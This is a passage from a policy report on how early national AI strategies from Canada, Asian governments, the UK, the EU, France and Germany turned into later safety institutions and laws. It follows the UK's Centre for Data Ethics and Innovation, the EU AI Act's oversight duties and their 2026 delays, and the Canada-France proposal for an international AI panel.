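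### Early texts or events after 2022

The safety institutes mostly came from events after 2022. The clearest evidence is from Canada. ISED's briefing note explains the government's decision to create the institute by citing rapid advances in AI, and gives the 2023 Bletchley Park and 2024 Seoul summits as background. It does not mention the 2017 strategy. The Logic reported that François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, first signalled his interest in such an institute at Bletchley Park. *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, also connects the institute's work to the Bletchley process.

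Other Canadian documents do link the institute to the earlier strategy, but more loosely. The government's launch announcement said the institute "complements" the 2017 strategy, not that it carries it out. The institute's research money goes through CIFAR, and Elissa Strome, who directs the 2017 strategy there, sits on its research council. The early strategy therefore gave Canada the organisations and researchers that made a safety institute easier to build, but not the idea of testing advanced models. Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy* interprets the 2026 strategy as an attempt to fill gaps left by the 2017 strategy and the failed act.

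Official explanations are imperfect evidence of where an idea came from. A minister who opens an institute days before an international meeting has more reason to mention the meeting than a seven-year-old budget. But the same party governed Canada in 2017 and 2024, so ministers had no partisan motive to hide a connection. If they had seen the institute as fulfilling a 2017 promise, they would probably have taken credit for it.

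The timing in Asia suggests the same thing. Japan's prime minister announced an institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. South Korea's government announced its plan at the summit it hosted in Seoul in May 2024, and Singapore gave its existing centre the new role that same month. All three countries belong to the international network of institutes that grew out of these summits. India was not on ISED's list of members.

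Guidelines and laws have older origins. Japan's 2024 guidelines for business state that they build on the 2019 principles, and they incorporated research guidelines that the communications ministry had drafted in 2017. This is the clearest stated link to earlier work in the five countries. In Singapore, dates as well as official statements support such a link. AI Verify came out six months before ChatGPT and tested principles drawn partly from the 2019 framework. India's 2025 guidelines took their seven principles from a committee of the central bank, not from the 2018 paper.

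South Korea's effort to pass a general AI law began before ChatGPT and the summits. Legislators introduced the first bills on AI in 2020, and in December of that year the government published a plan for legal reform that followed from its 2019 strategy. The National Assembly eventually merged 19 bills into the act. The duty on models trained with very large amounts of computing power probably came later, since it resembles the thresholds in President Biden's 2023 order and the European Union's AI Act, and the Korean strategies of 2018 and 2019 had nothing like it.

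The early provisions closest to safety had these outcomes by December 2026:

| Country | Early promise or proposal | Money for it | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI & Society programme (2017) | Less than C$8.75 million of C$125 million | CIFAR | Funded and institutionalized |
| Japan | Human-centric principles (2019) | No separate sum | Cabinet Office, then two ministries | Institutionalized through voluntary guidelines |
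| South Korea | Ethical standards and measures against harmful effects (2019) | No separate sum | Science ministry | Standards published; wider purpose institutionalized in the AI Basic Act |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework (2019) | No separate sum | Data protection and media regulators | Institutionalized through updates and voluntary testing tools |
| India | Ethics councils at research centres (2018) | None | No body with power to create them | Unverifiable |
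| India | Guidelines for each sector (2018) | None | Left to each sector | Partly carried out, in health and telecommunications |

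## United Kingdom, 2018 to 2025: an advisory centre promised a place in law

In 2018 the British government set up an advisory centre on the ethics of data and AI, and said it intended to give the centre a place in law. Canada and the four Asian governments offered no such protection in their early texts. Ministers dropped the plan in 2021 and broke up the centre in January 2025. Parliamentary answers record most of the steps in between, so this is one of the easier early promises to follow.

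### Three bodies and their budgets

The AI Sector Deal of April 2018 was an agreement between the government and the AI industry. It followed an independent review, by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, of how to make that industry grow. In the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018), ministers put the whole package at up to £0.95 billion, including up to £603 million of newly allocated money from government, industry and universities. Most of its measures concerned research, skills, data and business. Safety came in mainly through one of three new bodies:

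| Body | Remit | Owner | Separate budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Council | Bring together leaders from industry and universities, oversee the deal and advise ministers | Business and digital departments | None given |
| Office for AI | Carry out the deal and the government's wider AI strategy, and serve as the Council's secretariat | Joint unit of the same two departments | None given |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Advise on safe and ethical uses of data and AI | Digital department | £2.5 million for 12 months from early 2019 |

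The Treasury had already announced the Centre as a "world-first advisory body" in the autumn budget of 2017 (UK government, *Building the new economy*). Roger Taylor, the Centre's first chair, gave MPs the figure of £2.5 million in February 2019 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). He told them the money would not be enough to find out exactly where algorithms were in use across the economy. Taylor worked for the Centre two or three days a week and held another post at the exams regulator.

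The deal set a deadline of June 2018 for creating all three bodies and holding the Council's first meeting. In its May 2019 progress report, *AI Sector Deal* (2019), the UK government still expected that meeting by the summer, about a year late.

### What ministers promised in November 2018

The UK government consulted the public for 12 weeks on how the Centre should work and received over 100 responses. In its reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), it promised to put the Centre on a statutory footing "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and parliamentary time. Ministers called this the most effective way to secure the Centre's long-term credibility and accountability. Many respondents agreed that a law would give the Centre independence and authority, though most of them wanted a trial period first.

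This promise had no deadline, but the government also promised to respond to the Centre's substantive recommendations within six months. The Centre would write an annual report, which the minister would lay before Parliament.

Until Parliament passed the promised law, the Centre would be an advisory committee of the digital department, staffed by civil servants. Its chair answered to the minister and had to agree each year's work programme with him. The Centre had no regulatory powers, and respondents generally thought it should have none. Some businesses complained that the plans focused too much on ethics, while charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry might not be able to challenge bad practice.

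MPs asked Taylor what difference a statute would make. He didn't think it would make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway and could only give advice. He still thought it right in principle to secure an independent adviser in law, and hoped to address the matter early in 2020. Until then, he said, the board's independence would depend on how its members behaved. That was a reasonable view of the advice they would give, but a minister could close the board however independently they behaved.

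### How the promise lapsed

No bill appeared in early 2020. That July, an MP asked whether it was still government policy to make the Centre an independent statutory body. Replying for the digital department, Whittingdale (2020) said in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* that ministers were considering what the Centre should do, and that its status would depend on their decision.

Ministers announced the decision on 10 September 2021 in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The Centre's main job would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. Ministers said its status as an expert committee was "adequate" for this and that they were not planning a statutory footing "at this time". They also ended the requirement for the Centre to report annually to Parliament separately from its department.

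The reasoning is consistent in that a team that carries out ministers' policy has little need of protection from them. But ministers wanted a statute in 2018 because they were creating an independent adviser, and when they changed the Centre's role in 2021 they didn't explain who would give the independent advice instead. In a later answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the digital department said it had consulted on the Centre's functions and statutory status and considered the existing arrangement effective.

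The government also seems not to have kept its promise to reply within six months. The Centre published a review of online targeting in February 2020 and one of bias in algorithmic decisions at the end of that year. In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), dated 1 July 2021, Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, explained how the government had used both reviews. If this was the formal response, it came at least 16 months after the targeting review.

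Dowden credited that review with helping to shape policy on online safety, and listed the draft Online Safety Bill among the measures related to its subject. His examples for the bias review are weaker. They include a forthcoming innovation strategy that dealt with diversity in the technology sector, a new government digital office and a forum in which regulators cooperate. The forum planned to examine algorithms, but the government could have taken all of these steps without the Centre's advice.

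### A closed board and a new name

Alongside the statement of September 2021, ministers appointed a new advisory board that kept several of the old members. According to a notice on the UK government's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), the board closed on 9 September 2023, less than two months before the government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By then the Centre was part of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

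The government did not publicly announce the board's closure. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that officials had updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers. One member learned of the closure in August. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the interim chair, said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

The department said that the members' fixed terms had ended and that it would now consult a broader range of experts. The Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on the original board, asked about it in the House of Lords and received much the same answer, as Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) records. The fixed terms allowed the board to end in September, but they don't explain why ministers chose not to make new appointments, as they had in 2021. The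 change also made the advice harder for outsiders to see. Board members had come through the standard public appointments process and kept minutes, whereas the department could now consult an expert of its choice for each project.

On 6 February 2024 the Centre was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, replacing "ethics" in its title with "adoption". According to the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), the new name reflected its mission more accurately. A minister, Murray (2025), later wrote in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the change of name had not changed the remit, although the functions had evolved since 2018.

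The unit's staff grew by a tenth in the year it lost its board. According to Murray, it had 29.9 full-time equivalents at the end of the 2022–23 financial year and 32.9 a year later.

### Two answers about where the work went

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit came to an end in January 2025, after a change of government. Its blog post *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that its staff and work were moving to three other parts of DSIT, including the Government Digital Service, which runs digital services across government and had just been expanded.

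In October 2025 an MP asked a series of questions about the result. Ian Murray, the minister who replied, gave two answers a day apart that are hard to square:

| | 20 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which functions moved, and where? | How many staff do equivalent work now? |
| Government Digital Service | Took over public-sector work on responsible AI, algorithmic transparency and privacy technology | "No direct equivalence" between its functions and the unit's |
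| Rest of DSIT | AI assurance went to the AI Opportunities Unit, and research on public attitudes to the Digital Inclusion team | Other policy teams absorbed the unit's functions |
| Current staff | Not asked | No figure |

Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, is the more credible of the two on where the work went, because the list matches the unit's own announcement almost word for word. If the transparency work joined the Government Digital Service, the service does at least one thing the old unit did. The answer of 21 October may only mean that no single team in the service corresponds to the whole unit. Murray was responding to a request for staff numbers, and officials might have found it awkward to count people spread among larger teams.

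No figure comparable to the 32.9 posts of March 2024 has been published for the successors, so an outsider can't tell whether they employ about thirty people on this work or far fewer.

### What the Centre produced

The Centre's best-known product is probably the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in November 2021. It gives public bodies a common way to describe the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect people, so that citizens and journalists can find out which tools exist and what they are for. Take-up was low, and Marion Oswald, a departing board member, wrote in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) that the standard "deserves to be more widely known and adopted" across the public sector.

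The Centre's work on AI assurance came closest to safety. Assurance means checking whether a system works as its maker claims and giving buyers or the public the evidence. In June 2023 the Centre published a portfolio of assurance techniques. It also worked with the government's centre for self-driving vehicles to build ethical checks into future regulation, and helped the Ministry of Defence develop ethical principles for AI. Much of its other work dealt with fairness and privacy, including a British-American prize for privacy technology and a competition to reduce bias in real systems.

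The successor teams have since moved again. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Government Digital Service went to the department for digital, culture, media and sport, where the Centre had started in 2018. AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet mentions neither the transparency standard nor AI assurance.

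Dunlop called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank. One of her objections is that the AI minister now works across two departments and the Government Digital Service belongs to neither. This matters particularly for the Centre's old work, because an official who wants a ministry to record its algorithms may now sit in a different department from the people urging that ministry to use more of them.

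### Absorbed, or abandoned?

The government maintains that the Centre's purpose survived it. In the January 2025 announcement, officials argued that specialists in ethics and assurance would do more good close to the teams that promote the use of AI. This argument has some merit, because a specialist who sits with the team buying a system can object before anyone signs the contract, while a separate centre may hear of the system only afterwards. The government was not cutting back on AI in general. In February 2024, Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the staff of DSIT's AI policy directorate and its AI safety institute at roughly 200, about six times the size of the unit.

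Some people who worked with the Centre saw it differently. A former senior official told The Record that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing", and that by 2023 the Centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state. A former board member was surprised and disappointed that the government had not promoted the transparency standard in its March 2023 AI white paper. The same member said in Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* that there had been an option to continue the board.

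These witnesses are few and mostly anonymous, and Computer Weekly attributes the remark about ministers to a former board member, not an official. Oswald and three fellow members, who signed their names, were much more positive. They praised the Centre and its staff, and one had no doubt that it would remain a leading actor. However, they were writing on the Centre's own blog, where criticism of ministers would be unlikely.

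The quarrel was partly about what safety meant. In 2023 the prime minister was focused on frontier AI, and he gave a new taskforce £100 million to study its dangers, 40 times the Centre's first annual budget. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute. Lawrence thought that talk of artificial general intelligence framed the problem misleadingly, and asked what regulators needed to do now. The anonymous board member went further, suggesting that future risks appealed to politicians because focusing on them avoided the details of present ones.

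AI has advanced so quickly since then that work on the taskforce's subject needed the money. But testing frontier models does little to help someone whom a welfare department's software wrongly flags as a fraudster, and the Centre was one of the few government bodies that focused mainly on such problems. Ministers seem to have lost interest in the Centre even as they became far more interested in AI.

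The argument that the Centre was absorbed holds for its practical work, which counts as replaced, but not for its independence. Its specialists moved to new teams, but the public appointments, the annual report to Parliament and the promise of a reply within six months did not carry over. In January 2025 officials promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, but the Government Digital Service itself would set it up. The statutory footing counts as openly dropped since September 2021. Without it, ministers only had to edit a web page to close the Centre in 2023. With it, they would have had to defend the closure in a debate, although a government with a majority could still have repealed the statute.

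### The end of the AI Council, the Office for AI and the Sector Deal

The AI Council had less to do with safety. Its aims, set out in the UK government's *AI Council*, were mostly to support the growth and use of AI, and one of its three areas of focus included "tackling negative perceptions" of the technology. It was also non-statutory, and its 19 members came from universities, public bodies and companies such as DeepMind, BT and MasterCard. It published a roadmap of recommendations in January 2021, and the government later credited it with a key role in the National AI Strategy and the 2023 white paper.

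The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), published two weeks later, explained that members' terms were ending and that DSIT was establishing a wider group of expert advisers. The Centre's board would later get nearly the same explanation. At the end of October, Scully still wrote in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that the department "will be establishing" this group. Lawrence, who belonged to both the Council and the Centre's board, lost both seats within three months.

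The Office for AI became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence*, and a larger team took over its task of running AI policy. It is the clearest case of replacement among the three bodies. It also had the least need for independence, since it had always been an ordinary part of the civil service.

The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists 16 centres for doctoral training with up to £100 million in funding, £46 million for research fellowships, and guidance for public bodies on buying AI and explaining its decisions. It omits the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, perhaps only because ministers had described the Centre in 2018 as an addition to the deal.

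In June 2025 the UK government marked the Sector Deal as withdrawn and referred readers to its new industrial strategy. *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (UK government, 2019) is watermarked as withdrawn on 23 June. The withdrawal changed little in practice because the last of the three bodies had closed five months earlier.

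## European Union, France and Germany, 2018 to 2026: from ethics guidelines to binding law

The European Union (EU) turned voluntary guidelines into legal duties for developers, going much further than Britain, where ministers dropped a law that would have protected one advisory body. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains most of what an expert group recommended in 2019 on human oversight and technical robustness. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Newer duties for the most capable AI models, which the EU didn't foresee in its 2018 plan, already apply.

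### What the coordinated plan promised

The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with the member states, Norway and Switzerland. Its main text encouraged every member state to adopt a national strategy by mid-2019, with investment levels and implementation measures. The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to exceed €20 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, and then to rise gradually to €20 billion a year.

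Many governments were late. According to the dates in Van Roy, only ten of the 28 member states had published a strategy by the end of June 2019. Four countries still had none in 2024.

Most of the specific commitments on safety are in the annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018):

| Commitment or request | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
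| Ethics guidelines from an expert group | March 2019 | Published in April 2019 |
| Report on gaps in safety and liability law | Mid-2019 | Published in February 2020 |
| Regulatory sandboxes and public testing arrangements in member states | End of 2020 | Sandboxes now compulsory, with a deadline of August 2027 |
| Review of the plan | Every year | One full revision by 2024, in April 2021 |

The late report, the European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), identified a weakness in product law, which mostly assumed that a product stays the same after its sale, whereas an AI system may keep learning. It suggested human oversight throughout a product's life as a possible safeguard. The AI Act turned the 2018 request for sandboxes into an obligation, but the law firm VdA reports that member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set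 them up, more than six years after the original date.

The plan divided security into three questions: how AI could help the security services, how to protect AI systems from attack, and how to prevent malicious use. The Commission wanted cybersecurity requirements for AI, backed by a European certification scheme. It also restated the EU's position that people must keep control over decisions to use lethal force. Some member states proposed an international panel on AI similar to the one on climate change, an idea France and Canada were already pursuing together.

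### The expert group's guidelines

The Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set seven requirements, two of which deal most directly with safety and control.

The requirement on human oversight describes three arrangements. With a "human-in-the-loop", a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a "human-on-the-loop", a person takes part in the design and then monitors the system as it runs. With a "human-in-command", a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects, and decides when to use it and when to overrule it. The experts added that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

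The requirement on technical robustness and safety has four parts. A system should resist attacks, such as contamination of its training data. It should have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, such as switching to fixed rules or asking a person before continuing. It should be accurate, and its developers should be able to say how likely errors are. Its results should be reliable and reproducible, so that repeating an experiment under the same conditions produces the same behaviour.

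This was far more precise than the single sentence on safe and reliable AI in Lithuania's strategy of the same month. The experts also attached a list of questions that developers could use to check their own systems, and more than 350 organisations tested it before the group revised it in 2020. Developers did not have to use the list or act on their answers.

The group disagreed about the most serious dangers. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained publicly that it had softened a planned set of "red lines", including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, into "critical concerns". He called the result ethics washing. The guidelines covered loss of control only in a short passage on longer-term concerns. According to a footnote, some considered artificial general intelligence or superintelligence an example of such a concern, while many others thought them unrealistic. The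 group still recommended assessing these subjects regularly because the possible consequences were so large.

### How the two requirements became law

The Commission's white paper of February 2020 shows much of how the guidelines led to the Act. In it, the Commission reported that existing law already covered several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover human oversight, transparency or traceability. This gap was an argument for new law on those points.

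The white paper also warned that separate national schemes, such as Denmark's data ethics seal and Malta's voluntary certification, could split the European market. It cited Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which in October 2019 had proposed five levels of regulation, from no special rules for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. The AI Act has a similar structure. Early national promises therefore contributed to binding law partly because companies and the European Commission wanted to avoid 27 different sets of national rules.

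The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Three of the Act's articles contain most of what the experts had written about oversight and robustness.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the whole life of the AI system. The developer must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures to reduce them. It must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The 2019 guidelines asked for a process to assess risks but not for thresholds fixed before the test, which make it harder to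 explain away a bad result.

Articles 14 and 15 follow the guidelines more closely:

| Guidelines of 2019 | AI Act | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides when to use the system and can overrule it | Article 14(4)(d): overseers can decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Developers must design for this |
| A stop button or procedure for aborting safely | Article 14(4)(e): overseers can halt the system in a safe state | Developers must design for this |
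| A person can intervene in every decision | Article 14(5): two people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification | Applies to one use, with exceptions for police and border control |
| Less oversight requires more testing | Article 14(3): oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy | No explicit link to testing |
| Resistance to attack | Article 15(5): measures against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and other attacks | More detailed |
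| Fallback plan | Article 15(4): backup or fail-safe plans as possible means to robustness | One option among several |
| Accuracy, with known error rates | Article 15(1) and (3): an "appropriate" level, stated in the instructions | No minimum figure |
| Reliable and reproducible results | Article 15(1): consistent performance throughout the system's life | No mention of reproducibility |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer to build in the means of control, which Austria's and Denmark's early principles on human oversight did not. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight can still fail because a person who has seen a system give 500 good answers may approve the next one without reading it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency, but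 awareness may not be enough to overcome it.

A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products generally, now also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two laws overlap. The certification promised in 2018 has therefore become one of several ways to show that a system is secure.

### What the Act added and what it left out

The largest addition concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament pressed for rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers, but the final text includes binding duties.

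The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the South Korean threshold, so it covers more models. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which makes it harder for developers to avoid the rule by training more efficiently. Under Article 55, the developer of a designated or presumed systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks.

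A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply, and lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. In 2019, the expert group had given that subject only a short passage and a footnote. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show by other means that they meet their duties.

The guidelines applied to every AI system, but Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the Act apply only to high-risk ones. For other systems, the guidelines' seven requirements remain as principles in the Act's preamble and as material for voluntary codes. An AI agent that writes software, for example, is usually not high-risk, although it may run on a model that falls under Article 55. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the EU's position on human control over lethal force has no basis in it. Most developers of high-risk systems in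 areas such as hiring and credit can check their own compliance without an outside assessor.

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI, which will give victims of defective products a clearer claim. The new rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier for victims to prove that somebody's fault had caused an AI system to injure them, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a careless user of AI will therefore mostly depend on national law.

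### The delays of 2025 and 2026

According to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses and a year later for products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025) proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when technical standards were finished, with a final deadline. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, as the law firm Osborne Clarke reported in May 2026. They also restored a duty to register systems that a developer considers exempt from the high-risk rules, so that outsiders can see who claims an exemption. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk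 duties would have started.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; training of staff in the use of AI | Training duty weakened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; fines for developers of general-purpose models | None |
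| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by older generative systems | New bans; marking delayed by four months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Delayed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products | Delayed by 12 months |

As of 5 December 2026, the duties and bans in the first four rows apply, though those in the fourth row took effect just three days ago. A developer of a new frontier model must already assess systemic risks, and the Commission can fine it if it does not. But a company that sells software for choosing job applicants does not yet have to provide the human oversight that experts recommended in 2019.

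The lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Without standards, a small company could spend heavily on a testing method that an authority later rejected. But the duties have been public since 2024, and developers can measure accuracy or build a stop function without waiting for a standard. The fixed dates improve on the Commission's proposal because nobody can gain time by finishing the standards late. The EU could still postpone the duties again.

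A transitional rule weakens the duties further. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to release products shortly before December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

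The amendment also ended the Act's direct application to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Lawmakers rewrote the definition of a "safety component" to cover fewer systems. The preamble says that AI intended solely for convenience or efficiency has no safety function. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a convenience feature that can injure someone should remain covered, though some companies may read the preamble as exempting it.

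The amendment reduced some protections, but it also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. Lawmakers added that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but assigned no money for this.

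### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks how the EU spends its money, assessed whether the Commission had carried out its 2018 and 2021 plans effectively. Pingen (2024) reports in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts* that the audit covered coordination and regulatory reform from 2018 to 2023, measures to spread AI innovations after the 2018 plan, and research funding from 2014 to 2022. The audit mostly concerned investment and did not cover the AI Act, so it is good evidence on whether the Commission manages its plans well, but it can't show whether AI systems became safer.

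The European Court of Auditors found the investment targets vague and outdated, as the Commission hadn't changed them since 2018. Member states' expected contributions were also unclear, so nobody had an overview of the total. The auditors judged that the Commission's coordination with governments had only "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. EU-funded testing facilities were slow to start, and larger EU research budgets did not bring in much more private money.

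The auditors and the European Commission seem to disagree about EU spending. The auditors found it €600 million short because the research programme Horizon Europe started late in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). In its reply, *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the Commission said it had mobilised more than €3 billion in 2021 and 2022, well above its target of €1 billion a year. That figure refers to calls for proposals, so the two may be counting different stages of the same spending.

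The Commission conceded that the 2018 investment target "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and agreed to set a better one. It also agreed to monitor the plan regularly from 2025, though the 2018 plan had already promised an annual review. It defended its record on coordination by pointing out that 23 member states had adopted strategies, some of them late. It refused to agree national investment targets with governments, saying such targets could lead countries to duplicate each other's work.

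The auditors wanted the Commission to label all EU spending on AI by consistent criteria, but it refused. It said it was required to track spending across the whole budget only for climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and that adding AI would burden the recipients of EU funds. Horizon Europe funds research on the robustness, reliability and safety of AI, but if the Commission can't separate AI from the rest of its budget, outsiders have little chance of finding out how much it spends on safe AI.

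### France

France's strategy of March 2018 drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Villani wanted an ethics committee to lead public debate about algorithms, and state-certified experts to be able to audit them. President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy the day after the report came out and promised €1.5 billion over five years, mostly for research and industry.

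The French government set up the ethics committee as a pilot in December 2019, under the national committee on bioethics. The pilot committee published opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars, chatbots and AI in medical diagnosis. In May 2024 a presidential decree created a permanent committee on digital ethics, so this commitment counts as institutionalized. The decree gave the committee a firmer basis than the British Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation ever had, although a later president could repeal the decree without a vote in parliament.

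Villani's proposal for audits led to less. In 2020 the government created PEReN, a small technical unit that helps regulators analyse online platforms, but this is narrower than a corps of auditors for algorithms in general. From 2021, France also funded work on reliability through Confiance.ai, which brought together companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales to develop methods for trustworthy AI in critical systems. Its budget was about €45 million over four years. That is small next to €1.5 billion, but few early strategies led to any publicly identifiable spending on reliability.

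In January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit on AI, the French government announced a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, INESIA. It links PEReN with the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory, without creating a new legal entity. The institute's work resembles what Villani had in mind, since it gives the state its own experts to examine AI systems. The timing suggests that the summits influenced its creation more than the 2018 report did. INESIA cannot keep a model off the market. In France, as in other member states, that power comes from the AI Act.

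### Germany

In a 2020 recovery package, the German government raised the amount it planned to spend on AI by 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion. How much of this it spent is unclear, because several ministries ran the strategy and each paid for its own programmes. The research ministry put its AI funding at over €1.6 billion for the parliamentary term that began in 2021, but that figure leaves out the other ministries and the first years of the strategy, so it is not directly comparable with the €5 billion. Neither total included a separate sum for safety.

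The strategy also promised an observatory to track the effects of AI. The labour ministry opened it in March 2020, within its own think tank on digital work. Like Canada's AI & Society programme, it studied AI's effects on society more than the reliability of systems. It contributed to voluntary guidelines, published in 2022, for the use of AI in employment and social security offices. The guidelines addressed a real danger, because these offices make decisions about people's benefits. However, the observatory had no power to enforce them or to demand information from developers.

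The commitment to open the observatory counts as funded. The observatory did not become a supervisory body, and no statute protected it from a minister with other priorities. The Federal Office for Information Security did more technical work, publishing criteria in 2021 for auditing the security and robustness of cloud AI services. Customers can ask providers to meet these criteria.

Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy, to supervise AI systems under the AI Act. Unlike the observatory, the agency has experience inspecting and fining companies. It will not be able to enforce the Act's oversight and robustness requirements for high-risk systems until they take effect in December 2027.

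## The international panel on AI promised in 2018 and what it became

In 2018 the French and Canadian governments also jointly proposed an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change, which depended on other countries' support. It opened two years later as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), with a different task, and merged into the OECD's work on AI in 2024. By then the British government had commissioned an international report on AI safety, which was closer to the climate panel's work. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel on AI.

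### What France and Canada proposed

On 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted a summit of the G7 group of large democracies, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says they hoped the group would become a global reference point for research results and good practice. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that they modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's scientists review published research, and governments then approve the summary line by line. This process is slow, but a government can't easily dismiss a text that its own delegates accepted.

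That December the Prime Minister of Canada published a mandate for what was now the International Panel on AI. The panel would write reports and assessments when its members asked for them. The mandate listed eight possible themes, including privacy, the future of work and human rights. Safety was not one of them, although "Trust in AI" could have covered the reliability of systems. The mandate set no date for a first report and left open who would choose the experts and who would pay for their work.

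In May 2019, the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) described the plan in more detail. The panel would have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual meeting of experts. Member countries would commit to ten shared values, including innovation, transparency and democracy, but again not safety. France and Canada had committed to creating a panel, but not to having it study safety.

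*International AI ethics panel must be independent*, published in *Nature* in August 2019, argued that the panel needed support and protection from undue influence. One G7 government did not want the panel to exist, which was the more immediate problem.

### American resistance and a new name

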